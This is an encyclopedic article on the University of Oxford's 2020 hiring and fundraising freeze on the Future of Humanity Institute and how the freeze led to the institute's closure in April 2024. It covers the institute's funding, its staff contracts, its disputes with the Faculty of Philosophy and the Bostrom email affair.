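# Oxford's 2020 Hiring and Fundraising Freeze on the Future of Humanity Institute

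## The institute and its host faculty, 2005 to 2019

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, in 2005, and the university closed it on 16 April 2024. According to the closing statement on FHI's website, its department, the Faculty of Philosophy, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising starting in 2020. People still argue about the freeze because FHI's former members trace the loss of its researchers to it, while Oxford has said very little about its reasons and some insiders think FHI's own management caused much of the trouble.

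### A three-year project

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) studied the long-term future of humanity, and above all existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Hardly any academics worked on this in 2005. Bostrom announced four programmes on FHI's first web page, covering global catastrophes, ways of improving human abilities, the ethics of doing so, and the effects of technologies such as molecular manufacturing and artificial intelligence.

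Most of what outsiders know about FHI's dealings with the Faculty comes from FHI's side, much of it from the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024). Anders Sandberg, who wrote the report, had worked at FHI since January 2006 and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. According to Sandberg, the institute worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement in its early years, with European Union funding. Its focus shifted to AI after 2010, when a chapter Bostrom was writing for a book on existential risk grew into *Superintelligence*, the 2014 bestseller about the dangers of machines more capable than people. Teams on biological risks and AI governance followed.

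FHI's first funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. He gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). A small part of the gift paid for a few people at FHI for three years. Sandberg still calls the institute a "three-year project" (the quotation marks are his) when looking back on its nineteen years.

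Martin's gift reached FHI through the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, which funded research that spanned faculties. On a 2008 conference website, FHI staff described the institute as part of both the Philosophy Faculty and the School. The School supplied money and encouragement, while the Faculty handled appointments and accounts. Faculty staff interviewed Sandberg for his job, academics from outside FHI sat on the appointment panels, and grants had to reach a Faculty account before FHI could spend them. Sandberg recalls that the panels narrowed the choice of researchers because a candidate's work had to make sense to the outside members.

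The School's support ended in the following decade, though its web pages give different dates. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of direct funding, while a 2018 news item gives 2015. Sandberg's figures probably explain the gap, because the original £1.3 million ended in 2012 and a second round, £1.2 million for a programme on future technology, covered 2012 to 2014. FHI's researchers kept collaborating with the School afterwards, but a philosophy department processed their contracts and grants.

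### Growth and the 2018 grant

FHI began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. According to its *Annual Review 2016*, it had grown by a third in a year, to around 24 people, including research associates and support staff. Sandberg puts the peak at about 40 staff, just before the pandemic, plus a changing group of interns, summer fellows and visitors. They worked in Littlegate House, a drab office building in the centre of Oxford, with desks wherever they would fit.

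Ough writes that FHI employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers, and the doctoral students it supported came from fields as far apart as law, zoology and clinical medicine. Ough also writes that FHI had become larger than the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, but doesn't give a head count for either. This is hard to believe if the Faculty includes all the philosophers who teach in Oxford's colleges, though it may be true by a narrower measure, such as the number of externally funded research staff.

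The budget grew faster than the staff. By Sandberg's figures, FHI drew 60% of its funding up to 2016 from the Martin School, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin, which wanted help with a problem about shared risk models, and 20% from private donors. Together they gave a little over £4 million in about a decade, excluding research grants such as €2 million from the European Research Council. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and promised up to £13.3 million in 2018, about three times as much as the Martin School, Amlin and the private donors combined.

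The University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* describes Open Philanthropy's gift as the largest in the Faculty's history, with £6 million up front and further funds "contingent on hiring". The Oxford Martin School's version, *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), says the rest was for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute*, gives the same condition and the exact ceiling, £13,428,434 over three years. The largest parts were for biosecurity research, the AI governance team, and the Research Scholars Programme, a two-year scheme for early-career researchers under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. The page, last updated in January 2021, lists $12,250,810 as committed. That is well above £6 million at any exchange rate of those years, so a good deal of the conditional money did come through.

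More than half of the largest gift the Faculty had ever received therefore depended on FHI making appointments, which it could not do without the Faculty. Slow hiring would lose FHI funding as well as staff. Sandberg lists the Faculty's limited capacity to process hires as one reason much of the grant was never spent.

### Contracts with an end date

Nearly everyone at FHI depended on that office repeatedly, because Bostrom hired new recruits on fixed-term contracts, usually for two or three years. They then left unless FHI renewed their contracts. Sandberg estimates that FHI offered extensions to maybe 30% of the people it hired.

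FHI used fixed-term contracts deliberately. According to Sandberg, firing anyone at Oxford is practically impossible, so letting a contract expire was the only way to part with someone who had turned out to be a poor fit. This let FHI take risks on unusual candidates. Sandberg also thinks the contracts favored people who loved the work over people building a career, although an established academic with a permanent post and a family might decline such a contract for reasons that have little to do with careerism.

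Relying on fixed-term contracts meant that FHI had to recruit constantly. If all 40 people at its peak had been on such contracts, and 70% had left when their first one ended, FHI would have needed around ten appointments a year to stay the same size. The real number was lower because a core of senior researchers, such as Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord, stayed for well over a decade. Even so, FHI could not go a year without hiring and remain much the same, as an ordinary department can.

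### Friction with the Faculty

Hiring was the main source of friction with the Faculty well before 2020. FHI wanted people from many disciplines, but Sandberg writes that senior hires whose home discipline lay in another faculty were "nearly impossible to arrange". It was hardly easier to hire candidates without a conventional academic background, which in practice meant a postdoctoral post at an elite university. Sandberg adds that this sometimes kept FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough (*The Anti-Catastrophe League*, 2025) that the institute lost at least one recruit because the Faculty took so long.

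Bostrom told Ough in an interview that the Faculty thought of a job as a slot. For example, when its ancient philosophy teacher retired after forty years, it would look for another. A department with a fixed syllabus has good reason to work that way, since students need the lectures every year. FHI had no required teaching and changed its research topics as it saw fit, so it had no fixed list of posts to fill.

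Payments were also slow. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, FHI had to read and write 308 emails to get it paid into its account within the Faculty. One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of effort, "the Oxford", equal to that amount of work. Sandberg gives no date for the episode but describes it among the troubles of the final years, so it may have happened during the freeze.

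FHI had been seeking outside administrative help since at least 2017. That year the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a new US charity that hired contractors for university research groups and promised very little bureaucracy, applied for a grant. In the application, BERI (2017) listed FHI among the groups it expected to support and quoted FHI's director of research as hoping to benefit. BERI's staff did not mention the Faculty there, and remarked only that larger institutions often find it much harder to make quick decisions about money and staffing. Some of what irritated FHI was probably common to large universities.

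The Faculty had complaints of its own, which are publicly known only second-hand. Ough reports that FHI staff were reprimanded for using Gmail instead of the university's Outlook system and for travelling without filing risk assessments. Ough also heard that FHI had bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgotten to cancel it, and that the Faculty disapproved of the carelessness when it found itself paying the monthly charges. These were small matters, but someone in the Faculty's office had to deal with each of them, and by all accounts Bostrom spent little time maintaining relations with the people there.

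Niel Bowerman, assistant director of FHI from 2015 to 2017, gave Ough an explanation that went beyond paperwork. He said the Faculty valued peer-reviewed papers that appeared in prestigious journals and attracted citations, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

This explanation fits the history fairly well. In its first years FHI was short of money and had to earn its funding with the kind of work the Faculty valued. Between November 2005 and July 2007 its handful of researchers produced 40 journal papers, some of them on subjects they cared about less, to satisfy grants. That pressure eased as donors who set few conditions replaced academic funders, and Ough says the mismatch began to widen with the same change. However, the explanation comes from someone at FHI and is rather favourable to the institute. The closest available account of the Faculty's view comes from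 an Oxford academic in another department, who had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI.

Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse in 2018, when Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty. Timpson declined to comment, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with the general statement it had already issued on the closure, so neither of them confirmed or disputed the claim. The Faculty's workload could also explain the timing. The £13.3 million grant, the Research Scholars Programme and a new set of doctoral scholarships also arrived in 2018, and would have given the Faculty's office far more FHI business to handle, whoever was chair.

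In a 2018 poem, which Sandberg reprints, Bostrom called Oxford a "big creaky wheel" with a thousand rules to keep things from changing, but wrote that its inefficiency left "spaces and hiding places" where something odd like FHI could grow. He later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were piling up.

The staff saw danger as well. In 2019, a veteran of the institute told Ough for the book, they held a brainstorming session on existential risks to FHI itself. Everyone put ideas into a shared online document and voted them up or down. Many people suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and among the more specific entries the veteran remembered was "the hiring freeze". (Another entry, with ten votes, warned that too much of FHI's research ended up in private documents nobody else would read.)

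That is a year earlier than the date FHI gives for the freeze, and Ough, who puts it in late 2020, does not comment on the difference. A general ban on hiring in 2019 seems unlikely, because that summer FHI was advertising research posts at three grades, in subjects from machine learning to international relations, and hoped to make final offers by the end of September. The staff may have been guessing at what might come, or the Faculty may already have imposed a shorter or partial freeze, as Sandberg writes in one place of "hiring freezes", in the plural. It is also possible that the veteran, describing the document some five years later, used a name that staff learned only after it was written.

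## The freeze and its effects, 2020 to mid-2022

### Date, author and scope

FHI's written account of the freeze is a single sentence, which appears almost word for word in both Sandberg's final report and the closing statement on FHI's website. The sentence attributes the freeze to the Faculty but omits the month, reason and terms.

According to Ough, the hiring freeze came in late 2020, shocked the institute, and meant it could take on no new staff or research scholars. Staff had named a hiring freeze among the dangers to FHI the year before, so presumably the timing or severity shocked them. Ough mentions the fundraising freeze as one of several other measures but doesn't date it separately. One researcher, who had a job offer in late 2020 and started in October 2021, instead dated the hiring freeze to 2021 and recalled that the Research Scholars Programme tried and failed to recruit a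 new group that January.

Ough also writes that the university froze FHI's hiring, whereas Sandberg blames the Faculty. They could be describing the same decision, since the Faculty is part of the university. Oxford's job description for an FHI post, *Senior Research Scholar*, lists the Faculty of Philosophy as the department and Humanities as the division. The order could have come from the Faculty's office, the division or the central administration, and nobody on Oxford's side has said publicly which.

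Neither the university nor the Faculty appears to have published the decision, so it is unclear whether the freeze covered contract renewals as well as new posts, or whether it had an end date. Ough writes that it occasionally eased after negotiation, but he gives no example of a hire that FHI made this way.

Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed the aim was to throttle FHI's work. They may be right, but the Faculty's limited capacity to process hires, which Sandberg himself mentions, could also explain the measures. An office that couldn't keep up with FHI's appointments would have had a reason to stop new ones, and to stop new grants too, since most of FHI's grants paid for more appointments.

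### The university's pandemic freeze

Oxford announced a university-wide hiring freeze in 2020. In April the vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, told staff by email that it would last an initial 12 months, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus*. The university had about 15,000 employees and expected the pandemic to damage its finances. A freeze at FHI "starting in 2020" could in principle have been just the university-wide freeze.

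The details don't fit very well, though. *University staff applicants not informed of hiring freeze before applying*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, describes a freeze on internally funded posts. The University of Oxford's *Recruitment Protocol Glossary* likewise defines the rules as a way to manage "University-funded staff numbers and salary costs". The Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences' *Recruitment Process during COVID-19* (2020) gives separate rules for posts funded entirely from outside, and some of the department's recruitment was still going ahead in June. Donors provided most of FHI's money by then, so many of its posts should have counted as externally funded.

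Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor, also seems to have expected hiring to continue. Its page *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* lists two more grants, totaling £1,298,023, that it recommended in May 2020, a month after the vice-chancellor's email. It would have been strange to fund more scholars then if FHI had just lost the right to take them on.

The pandemic freeze was also due to end, or at least be reviewed, in spring 2021, while FHI was still struggling with its own freeze in 2022. The researcher who started in October 2021 recalled that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), another institute in the same Faculty, kept recruiting long after FHI had stopped.

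The pandemic may still explain part of the freeze. The university's rules applied to every department, and no public source shows how the Philosophy Faculty treated externally funded posts in the first months. Some FHI appointments may have stalled in the spring and summer of 2020 for the same reasons as appointments in other departments. But a general measure against a budget shortfall can't explain a restriction that outlasted it and also covered fundraising.

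### Shrinking without dismissals

The freeze was so damaging because FHI used fixed-term contracts. These still expired on schedule, but most of the posts then stayed empty, so the institute could shrink without the Faculty dismissing anyone.

A made-up example gives an idea of the speed. Suppose that an institute has 40 people, all on fixed-term contracts, that it extends 30% of the contracts whenever they end, and that it can't hire anyone. It has 12 people after one full round of contracts (40 × 0.3) and about 4 after two (12 × 0.3). If the end dates are spread evenly, the numbers fall as follows:

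| Time since the freeze | Two-year contracts | Three-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 |
| 1 year | 26 | 31 |
| 18 months | 19 | 26 |
| 2 years | 12 | 21 |
| 3 years | 8 | 12 |
| 4 years | 4 | 9 |

At the real institute, the core of long-serving senior researchers mostly stayed. If 8 of the 40 had been permanent in practice, about 18 people would have been left after one round and 11 after two. The negotiated thaws may also have brought in a few others. But people could resign before their contracts ended, and seeing colleagues leave without being replaced probably made that more likely.

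Only one figure is available to compare with the example. Ough writes that FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level by June 2022, which by his dating was roughly 18 months after the hiring freeze. He doesn't give the 2017 number, but FHI had counted around 24 people in 2016 and was growing, so it was perhaps in the mid to high twenties. That would mean FHI had lost about a third of its people since its peak of about 40.

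This is close to the 26 in the right-hand column, but the match is partly luck. The example leaves out the departure of FHI's largest team as a group in 2021, so fewer people must have left because their contracts ran out than the table implies. FHI may have extended more than 30% of contracts once it could no longer replace anyone, or the thaws may have allowed more than former staff remember. The two headcounts may also have included different kinds of people.

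The research scholars were the most vulnerable to the freeze. The university advertised the senior version of the post as a 24-month contract paying £32,236 to £36,609, and the scheme relied on new groups replacing those that left. Without them, it would be empty within two years of the last intake unless FHI could find the scholars other jobs. Sandberg writes that FHI lost its lead researchers and "especially" its junior ones because of the freeze.

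But FHI had chosen these contracts. Sandberg admits in his blog post *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024) that the resulting turnover was not great for people's careers and "really bit us once we could not hire".

### Money that FHI could not spend

Donors could do little about the freeze because only the Faculty could appoint researchers, even if a donor paid the salary. Sandberg lists the freeze second, after the Faculty's slow hiring, among the reasons so much of the 2018 grant was never spent.

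After the closure, a commenter on an online forum inferred from this that FHI had had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020. The terms of the grant make that figure doubtful. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists a sum committed by January 2021 that was worth about £9 million to £10 million at the exchange rates of those years. That was the total since 2018, so it included whatever FHI had already spent during two of its busiest years. The remaining £3 million or £4 million of the grant was still conditional.

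At a rough guess, around £7 million of the grant was left at the end of 2020. This assumes that the grant had been paying for 20 people at £60,000 a year each, including overheads, which would have used some £2.7 million since autumn 2018. Other grants would add to the balance, and a higher wage bill would reduce it. The commenter's argument that the fundraising freeze alone wasn't fatal still holds at £7 million, because a shrinking institute could have lived on that for years.

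An earlier version of the grant page, published by the foundation Good Ventures, shows that Open Philanthropy had already committed $12,066,810 by September 2019, so it added only about $184,000 over the next sixteen months. FHI's hiring may have leveled off a year before the freeze, because the Faculty's office couldn't process any more hires or because the pandemic interfered. Or the early commitments may have covered posts that FHI had not yet filled. In either case, the freeze does not account for all of the unspent money.

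Offers of funding continued during the fundraising freeze. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3,121,861 over two years, to be paid through the university, for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers. It isn't clear whether Oxford made an exception for this grant or the donor expected the freeze to end. According to the researcher who had joined in October 2021, the Research Scholars Programme had still not taken on any new scholars at the start of 2023.

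Open Philanthropy recommended a smaller grant of $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operational expenses by a different route, through a charity called Effective Ventures Foundation UK. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* dates the grant to November 2021. The funder doesn't explain why it used the charity, but the most likely reason is that money held by a charity did not have to pass through the Faculty's accounts. The grant could pay for office work and outside help, but it could not create a research post at Oxford.

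### A forecasting project and a team

One project had funding trouble even before the hiring freeze. Early in the pandemic, FHI researchers had set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which, according to Sandberg, reached 10,000 users a day and supplied analysis to officials in several governments. Jan Kulveit, who led the forecasting, wanted to expand it to medium-range global forecasts that could warn of a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. Ough writes that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

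Kulveit told Ough that this was frustrating because "we had the best forecasters and some idea about what was coming". He attributed the delay to the crisis moving faster than universities process grants, and worried that the same would happen with other risks FHI studied. Ough adds that FHI staff thought such delays were costing lives. That is hard to establish, because governments would have had to believe the forecasts and act on them, and many other forecasts were already available. A project meant to warn of a second wave must have needed its money around the middle of 2020, when the university was dealing with the pandemic in every department, so the delay looks more like ordinary slowness than part of the freeze.

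In 2021, during the pandemic, FHI moved from Littlegate House to Trajan House, an office building on the outskirts of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. Ough describes rooms full of cardboard boxes that stayed unopened for months, and senior staff who came in less often than before. Some of this was due to the pandemic rather than the Faculty.

FHI's largest single loss came in 2021, when its AI governance team left the university and became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Allan Dafoe had joined FHI in 2017 to start the programme, which grew into the institute's biggest team. Sandberg writes that the team left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty administration", and that it went on to great success.

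That is FHI's version, and it is plausible, since a team that wanted to grow could hardly stay where it wasn't allowed to hire. But elsewhere in the final report, Sandberg writes that FHI normally found a neglected topic, built it up and then let it go, so GovAI might have left sooner or later without the freeze. The freeze did change how the departure affected those who stayed, because FHI could not fill the vacancies to start something new, as it had done before.

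### The appeal and the letter

FHI also tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to tell the vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this "did not go down well" with Oxford. Ough doesn't date the appeal or report an answer. The attempt was understandable, given how much of Open Philanthropy's money was sitting unused, but it probably looked bad to the Faculty, which already found FHI difficult and now had a rich donor asking its superiors to loosen the rules.

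Some of the blame within FHI fell on Bostrom as well as Oxford. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021 and sent Bostrom a letter, which also went to the staff and some of the institute's allies. Cotton-Barratt later showed it to Ough, who describes it as gentle in tone but serious in substance. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that the institute had suffered because Bostrom put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university.

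The letter matters as evidence because Cotton-Barratt wrote it in the middle of the freeze. Nearly everything else that FHI's people have said publicly about these years dates from after the closure, when they had reason to defend the institute's memory or their own part in it. Cotton-Barratt had just given up his job and was writing to colleagues who could check what he said. But he was a manager at odds with his director, and he described the conflict from his own side.

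The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and the staff were dismayed. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", a product of the extreme openness common among effective altruists, and that it "set us back administratively by about a year". He doesn't say what FHI had been about to obtain from the Faculty. If the letter did do that much damage, it was probably because one of FHI's own senior staff was confirming what people at the Faculty already thought. Bostrom's account of the letter's effect and Cotton-Barratt's account of the cause could then both be right. Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that he had hoped to help FHI become "the best version of itself".

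By then the Faculty had its own doubts about the arrangement. One former researcher recalled that the Faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022. A commenter in the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday* described being consulted in what was probably the same review, which covered FHI's position within Oxford and the options for it. The commenter wrote that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" at the time. Oxford doesn't seem to have published the findings.

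The effects of the freeze help explain why Bostrom later wished he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020. FHI was then at or near its largest. Its researchers could have left together and looked for a new home with their donors' support, as Dafoe's team did in 2021, instead of leaving one by one as their contracts ended. But closing would also have put later work at risk. In 2021 FHI co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, and Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General. FHI also began a research programme on digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be sentient. And nobody at FHI could have known in 2020 how long the freeze would last.

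The administrative work did not shrink as the staff did, and much of it fell to Tanya Singh, who had arrived in 2017 and held several senior operations posts. In the final report, Sandberg quotes Bostrom's recollection that she worked "literal 21 or 22 hour workdays" for weeks on end. Singh left in June 2022. The Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator, who covered a fraction of her hours.

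## From mid-2022 to the closure in April 2024

Some of what happened to FHI after mid-2022 may have made the Faculty less willing to lift the freeze, which had begun in 2020. Most of it also did more harm because FHI could not replace the people it lost.

### The second half of 2022

When Singh left in June 2022, the freeze kept FHI from simply advertising her job, so it relied on a part-time administrator lent by the Faculty. The loan counts a little against the staff's theory that the Faculty wanted to throttle FHI, because the Faculty didn't have to lend anyone. But FHI, which had complained about the Faculty's administration for years, now had even less administration of its own. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that it "felt like FHI was dying a slow death". Singh called it "death by a thousand paper cuts".

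FHI's staff also lost the ability to update their website in 2022. Sandberg mentions this only in an appendix on the institute's mission statements, to explain why a rather boastful one from 2020 was the last, and doesn't say what went wrong. The university may have restricted access, or the people who knew how to run the site may have left. A former researcher complained in early 2023 that parts of the site were years out of date, so some of the neglect began before the lockout. A shortage of support staff would explain both the neglect and the lockout.

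Research continued. The Future of Humanity Institute lists a 2023 paper on consciousness in AI systems among its key publications. That year it also helped run a workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's workings into a computer, and many participants from its first such workshop in 2007 returned. But Ough writes that the seminars and informal gatherings were dwindling by late 2022.

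### The collapse of FTX

For a few months in 2022, FHI's staff had some reason for optimism. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had become one of the largest funders of effective altruism, and he and his allies were planning to give away much more from their base in the Bahamas. Ough describes people from Trajan House, including FHI staff, travelling back and forth all summer. Hammond remembered the mood as "pretty buoyant". Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved.

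FTX collapsed in November 2022. (Ough gives October, but the company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.) Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Ough writes that the scandal damaged the reputation of FHI along with the rest of effective altruism. He also imagines that it must have annoyed people in the Faculty, but he quotes nobody there, so it is unclear whether the affair changed any decision about FHI.

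FHI probably lost little money directly from FTX's collapse. By July 2022 FTX's grant-making arm, the Future Fund, had recommended $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, FHI's neighbour in Trajan House, and $7,500 for a student to spend a summer at FHI. The freeze would have applied to a large grant to FHI itself anyway. The collapse probably mattered more to any plan to leave Oxford, because an independent institute would have needed donors and one of the richest could no longer give.

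### The 1996 email

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that someone was searching the archives of the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in using technology to transform human life. The searcher was Émile P. Torres, one of the best-known critics of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority. Torres, who had once supported longtermism, had found a racist email that Bostrom sent to the list in 1996 as a 23-year-old student in London.

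The email was part of a discussion about offensive ways of communicating. Bostrom wrote that he liked blunt and even repugnant statements as long as they were correct. His example was a sentence calling Black people "more stupid" than white people, which he said he liked and thought was true. He denied disliking Black people, but used a racial slur to describe how most readers would understand him.

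Bostrom published the message himself on 9 January in *Apology for an Old Email*, hoping to do so before Torres could. He called it "disgusting", said it had never represented his views, and wrote that he had apologized within 24 hours of sending it. He considered it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care sometimes led to differences in cognitive ability. He said the question of whether genes contributed to differences between groups was outside his expertise and left it to others. He then discussed eugenics at some length, rejecting it in the usual sense of the word but favouring wide parental choice about genetic screening and some forms of enhancement.

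Many people who condemned the email also disliked the apology. They objected that Bostrom had reproduced the slur in full, digressed into eugenics, and left open part of the claim he was supposed to be retracting. Some FHI staff disapproved, and a former member told Ough the apology was "insensitive". Torres and other critics took both documents as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism. Bostrom's defenders replied that he had rejected the email without reservation, and that a philosopher had no duty to take a position on a scientific question outside his field. That fairly answers the demand for a scientific opinion, but it doesn't explain why the director of an institute already in trouble with its university would publish such a text, apparently without having anyone check it first.

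According to Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, one Black philosophy student said the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its Black students. A university spokesperson told the newspaper that the university and the Faculty were investigating, and that the university condemned his views "in the strongest terms possible". On 13 January the Faculty published its own statement, in which it said that it did not moderate its members' opinions but that there was "no room for hate speech", and its board rejected both the views and the language in the email. The chair of the board sent the statement to every philosophy student, with advice on where to find support.

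The university suspended Bostrom during the investigation, and he could not contact his colleagues or do anything connected with FHI. Ough heard that when staff asked the university what would happen to the institute, it refused to speak to them because this was a matter for the director. They couldn't ask the director either, and a former colleague told Ough that Bostrom was "an extreme stickler for rules".

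On 10 August 2023 the investigators decided in Bostrom's favour. They wrote, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted that his apology was sincere. Bostrom added an excerpt from their letter to the page with the apology. He chose the excerpt, and it omits part of the text, so it may not show everything the investigators thought of his conduct. They mentioned the distress his actions had caused and welcomed his efforts to educate himself. But the university had publicly condemned him seven months earlier, so it had no obvious reason to be lenient.

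The director returned to work, but by then FHI had lost much of a year in which it badly needed someone to negotiate for it. It had also lost at least one more researcher. The last full-time member of its biosecurity group resigned after the apology and blamed the director's "careless attitude" towards social justice and basic decency. Because of the hiring freeze, FHI could not advertise the vacancy.

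The affair may also have prolonged the freeze. During the investigation, an anonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that the freeze would last as long as Bostrom remained director. The same writer said the Faculty had imposed it until FHI resolved its administrative problems. If so, the email gave the Faculty another reason to distrust FHI's management but did not start the dispute. FHI had already failed for two years to get the freeze lifted, so it is impossible to tell how much the email prolonged it.

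### Four ways out

Throughout these years, FHI's senior staff looked for a way to save the institute. Ough lists four plans but doesn't date them, so it isn't clear which they discussed before the email came to light and which afterwards.

Under the most modest plan, Bostrom would have kept directing the research while a chief executive took over the management. This would have addressed most of Cotton-Barratt's 2021 complaints. Ough doesn't explain why it didn't happen. An outside chief executive would have been a new appointment, which the freeze ruled out unless the Faculty made an exception, and Singh, who knew the administration best, had left. During the suspension, Bostrom could not discuss the idea with his staff. In early 2023, outsiders suggested similar arrangements, such as appointing a co-director or giving Bostrom a purely academic post. One commenter had heard that he might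 have considered stepping down, but that the row over the apology had made this less likely. This is hearsay, but he may well not have wanted to look as if he had been forced out.

The staff also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, which govern themselves and employ their own fellows. A willing college might have been able to appoint researchers without going through the Faculty. Neither FHI nor any college has explained publicly why this failed or how far the discussions went. A college would have had to take on the contracts, grants and administration that the Faculty was struggling with, and after January 2023 it would also have had to defend the decision to its students.

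Talks with the Department of Physics appear to have gone further, since Ough calls them discussions about a transfer. FHI had some connection to the field, as Bostrom had studied physics and Sandberg was working on the physical limits of what advanced civilizations could achieve. Ough reports that FHI's staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move, but he doesn't say what the Faculty allegedly did or name a witness.

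It is also hard to see what the Faculty would have gained. If it found FHI a burden, a transfer would have removed the burden without the embarrassment of a closure. Perhaps it wanted to keep FHI's grants, or thought the institute should not survive anywhere in Oxford, but there is no public evidence for either motive. Physics may have lost interest after seeing the paperwork or the news. However, any department considering taking FHI in would have taken criticism from the Faculty seriously, and the staff might easily have experienced such criticism as sabotage.

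The remaining option was to become independent of Oxford. GovAI had done this in 2021 and done well, but FHI's remaining staff valued their association with the university and were reluctant to give it up. Their reluctance made sense while there was still a chance of staying. Oxford's name helped a small group with unusual ideas get a hearing from governments and other academics, and leaving would have meant finding new funding, premises and administrators with hardly any support staff. But the institute shrank each year they waited, leaving less of it to move.

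### The last months

In late 2023, a few months after Bostrom's return, the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, including researchers who had been there since the early years. The Faculty may have been waiting for the investigation to end before deciding FHI's future, but it hasn't said so.

Sandberg writes that the Faculty "announced" the decision, which suggests that the staff knew their contracts would run out. They seem to have known much less about when the institute would close. Hammond described the period as a "weird limbo". In March 2024 a university IT worker came to his desk in Trajan House and told him that FHI was closing down and that he would have to return his computer. Hammond wasn't surprised to hear it that way, because he thought it typical of how the university was communicating by then. He and his colleagues left, and the university's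 staff forbade the other organizations in the building from using the empty room.

The university closed FHI on 16 April 2024. The Faculty had made the decision about the contracts, but Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Oxford University had taken the "difficult decision" to close the institute. It isn't known whether the Faculty asked for the closure or the central administration proposed it.

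Bostrom told Ough that the university said it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and, when he asked, that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford hasn't contradicted him, but its denial is weak evidence. After clearing Bostrom in August, the university could hardly have admitted to closing his institute over the same email, whatever individual officials thought. The stronger reason to doubt that the email was decisive is that FHI was already in serious trouble when it surfaced. The freeze was about two years old by then, and many researchers had left because of it.

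Bostrom was in a chalet in the Alps, working on a book, when FHI closed. He told Ough it was a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to "let us bleed out". In Oxford, Ord invited the remaining staff and some friends of the institute to a pub, the Holly Bush, for what they now call its wake. In his eulogy he said that FHI's death had been "over-determined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Afterwards he put the closing statement online, although FHI had lost control of its website two years earlier. He could probably do this because the statement went up at a new address outside the university's domain.

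## What FHI, Oxford and the press said after the closure

FHI gave its account first. According to the Oxford Times, Sandberg's final report came out on 12 April 2024, four days before the institute closed. The closing statement on FHI's website followed within days. Oxford's first comment was three sentences long, so journalists who covered the closure that spring had a detailed account from FHI but almost nothing from the university. Meanwhile, former staff began to argue online about whether FHI's account was fair.

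### FHI's account

Sandberg writes of a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" in FHI's final years. He thinks FHI's fast and flexible way of working did not fit with the Faculty's rigid rules and slow decisions. Bostrom agrees. Cherwell quoted him on a "pressure to conform", and he told Ough that the situation with the Faculty was "intolerable", though he was gentle about the people who worked there.

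Bostrom sounded calmer about the closure on his own website, where he wrote that FHI had "basically served out its purpose" because many more people now supported its kind of work. He mentioned the "increasingly stifling" bureaucracy only in parentheses. Sandberg thinks FHI closed too early and could have achieved far more.

The evidence for the suffocation is mostly anecdotal. It includes the small grant that took 308 emails and the nap room in Trajan House, which the neighbouring charities could use but university regulations barred FHI's staff from using. One anecdote comes from outside FHI, from an anonymous academic whose links to the Faculty Ough does not describe. The academic told Ough it was either amusing or terrifying that "this research SAS team was killed by paperwork" (the SAS is a British special forces unit).

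Some of the best evidence against FHI's account is in its own final report. In a section called "Where we failed", Sandberg admits that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to form a stable relationship with the Faculty. He also admits to "serious missteps" in FHI's communications with other parts of the university, whose reactions its staff had misjudged. He doesn't say which messages he means, but the request that Open Philanthropy lobby the vice-chancellor may have been one. He advises anyone in a similar position to find friendly "translators and bridgebuilders" nearby.

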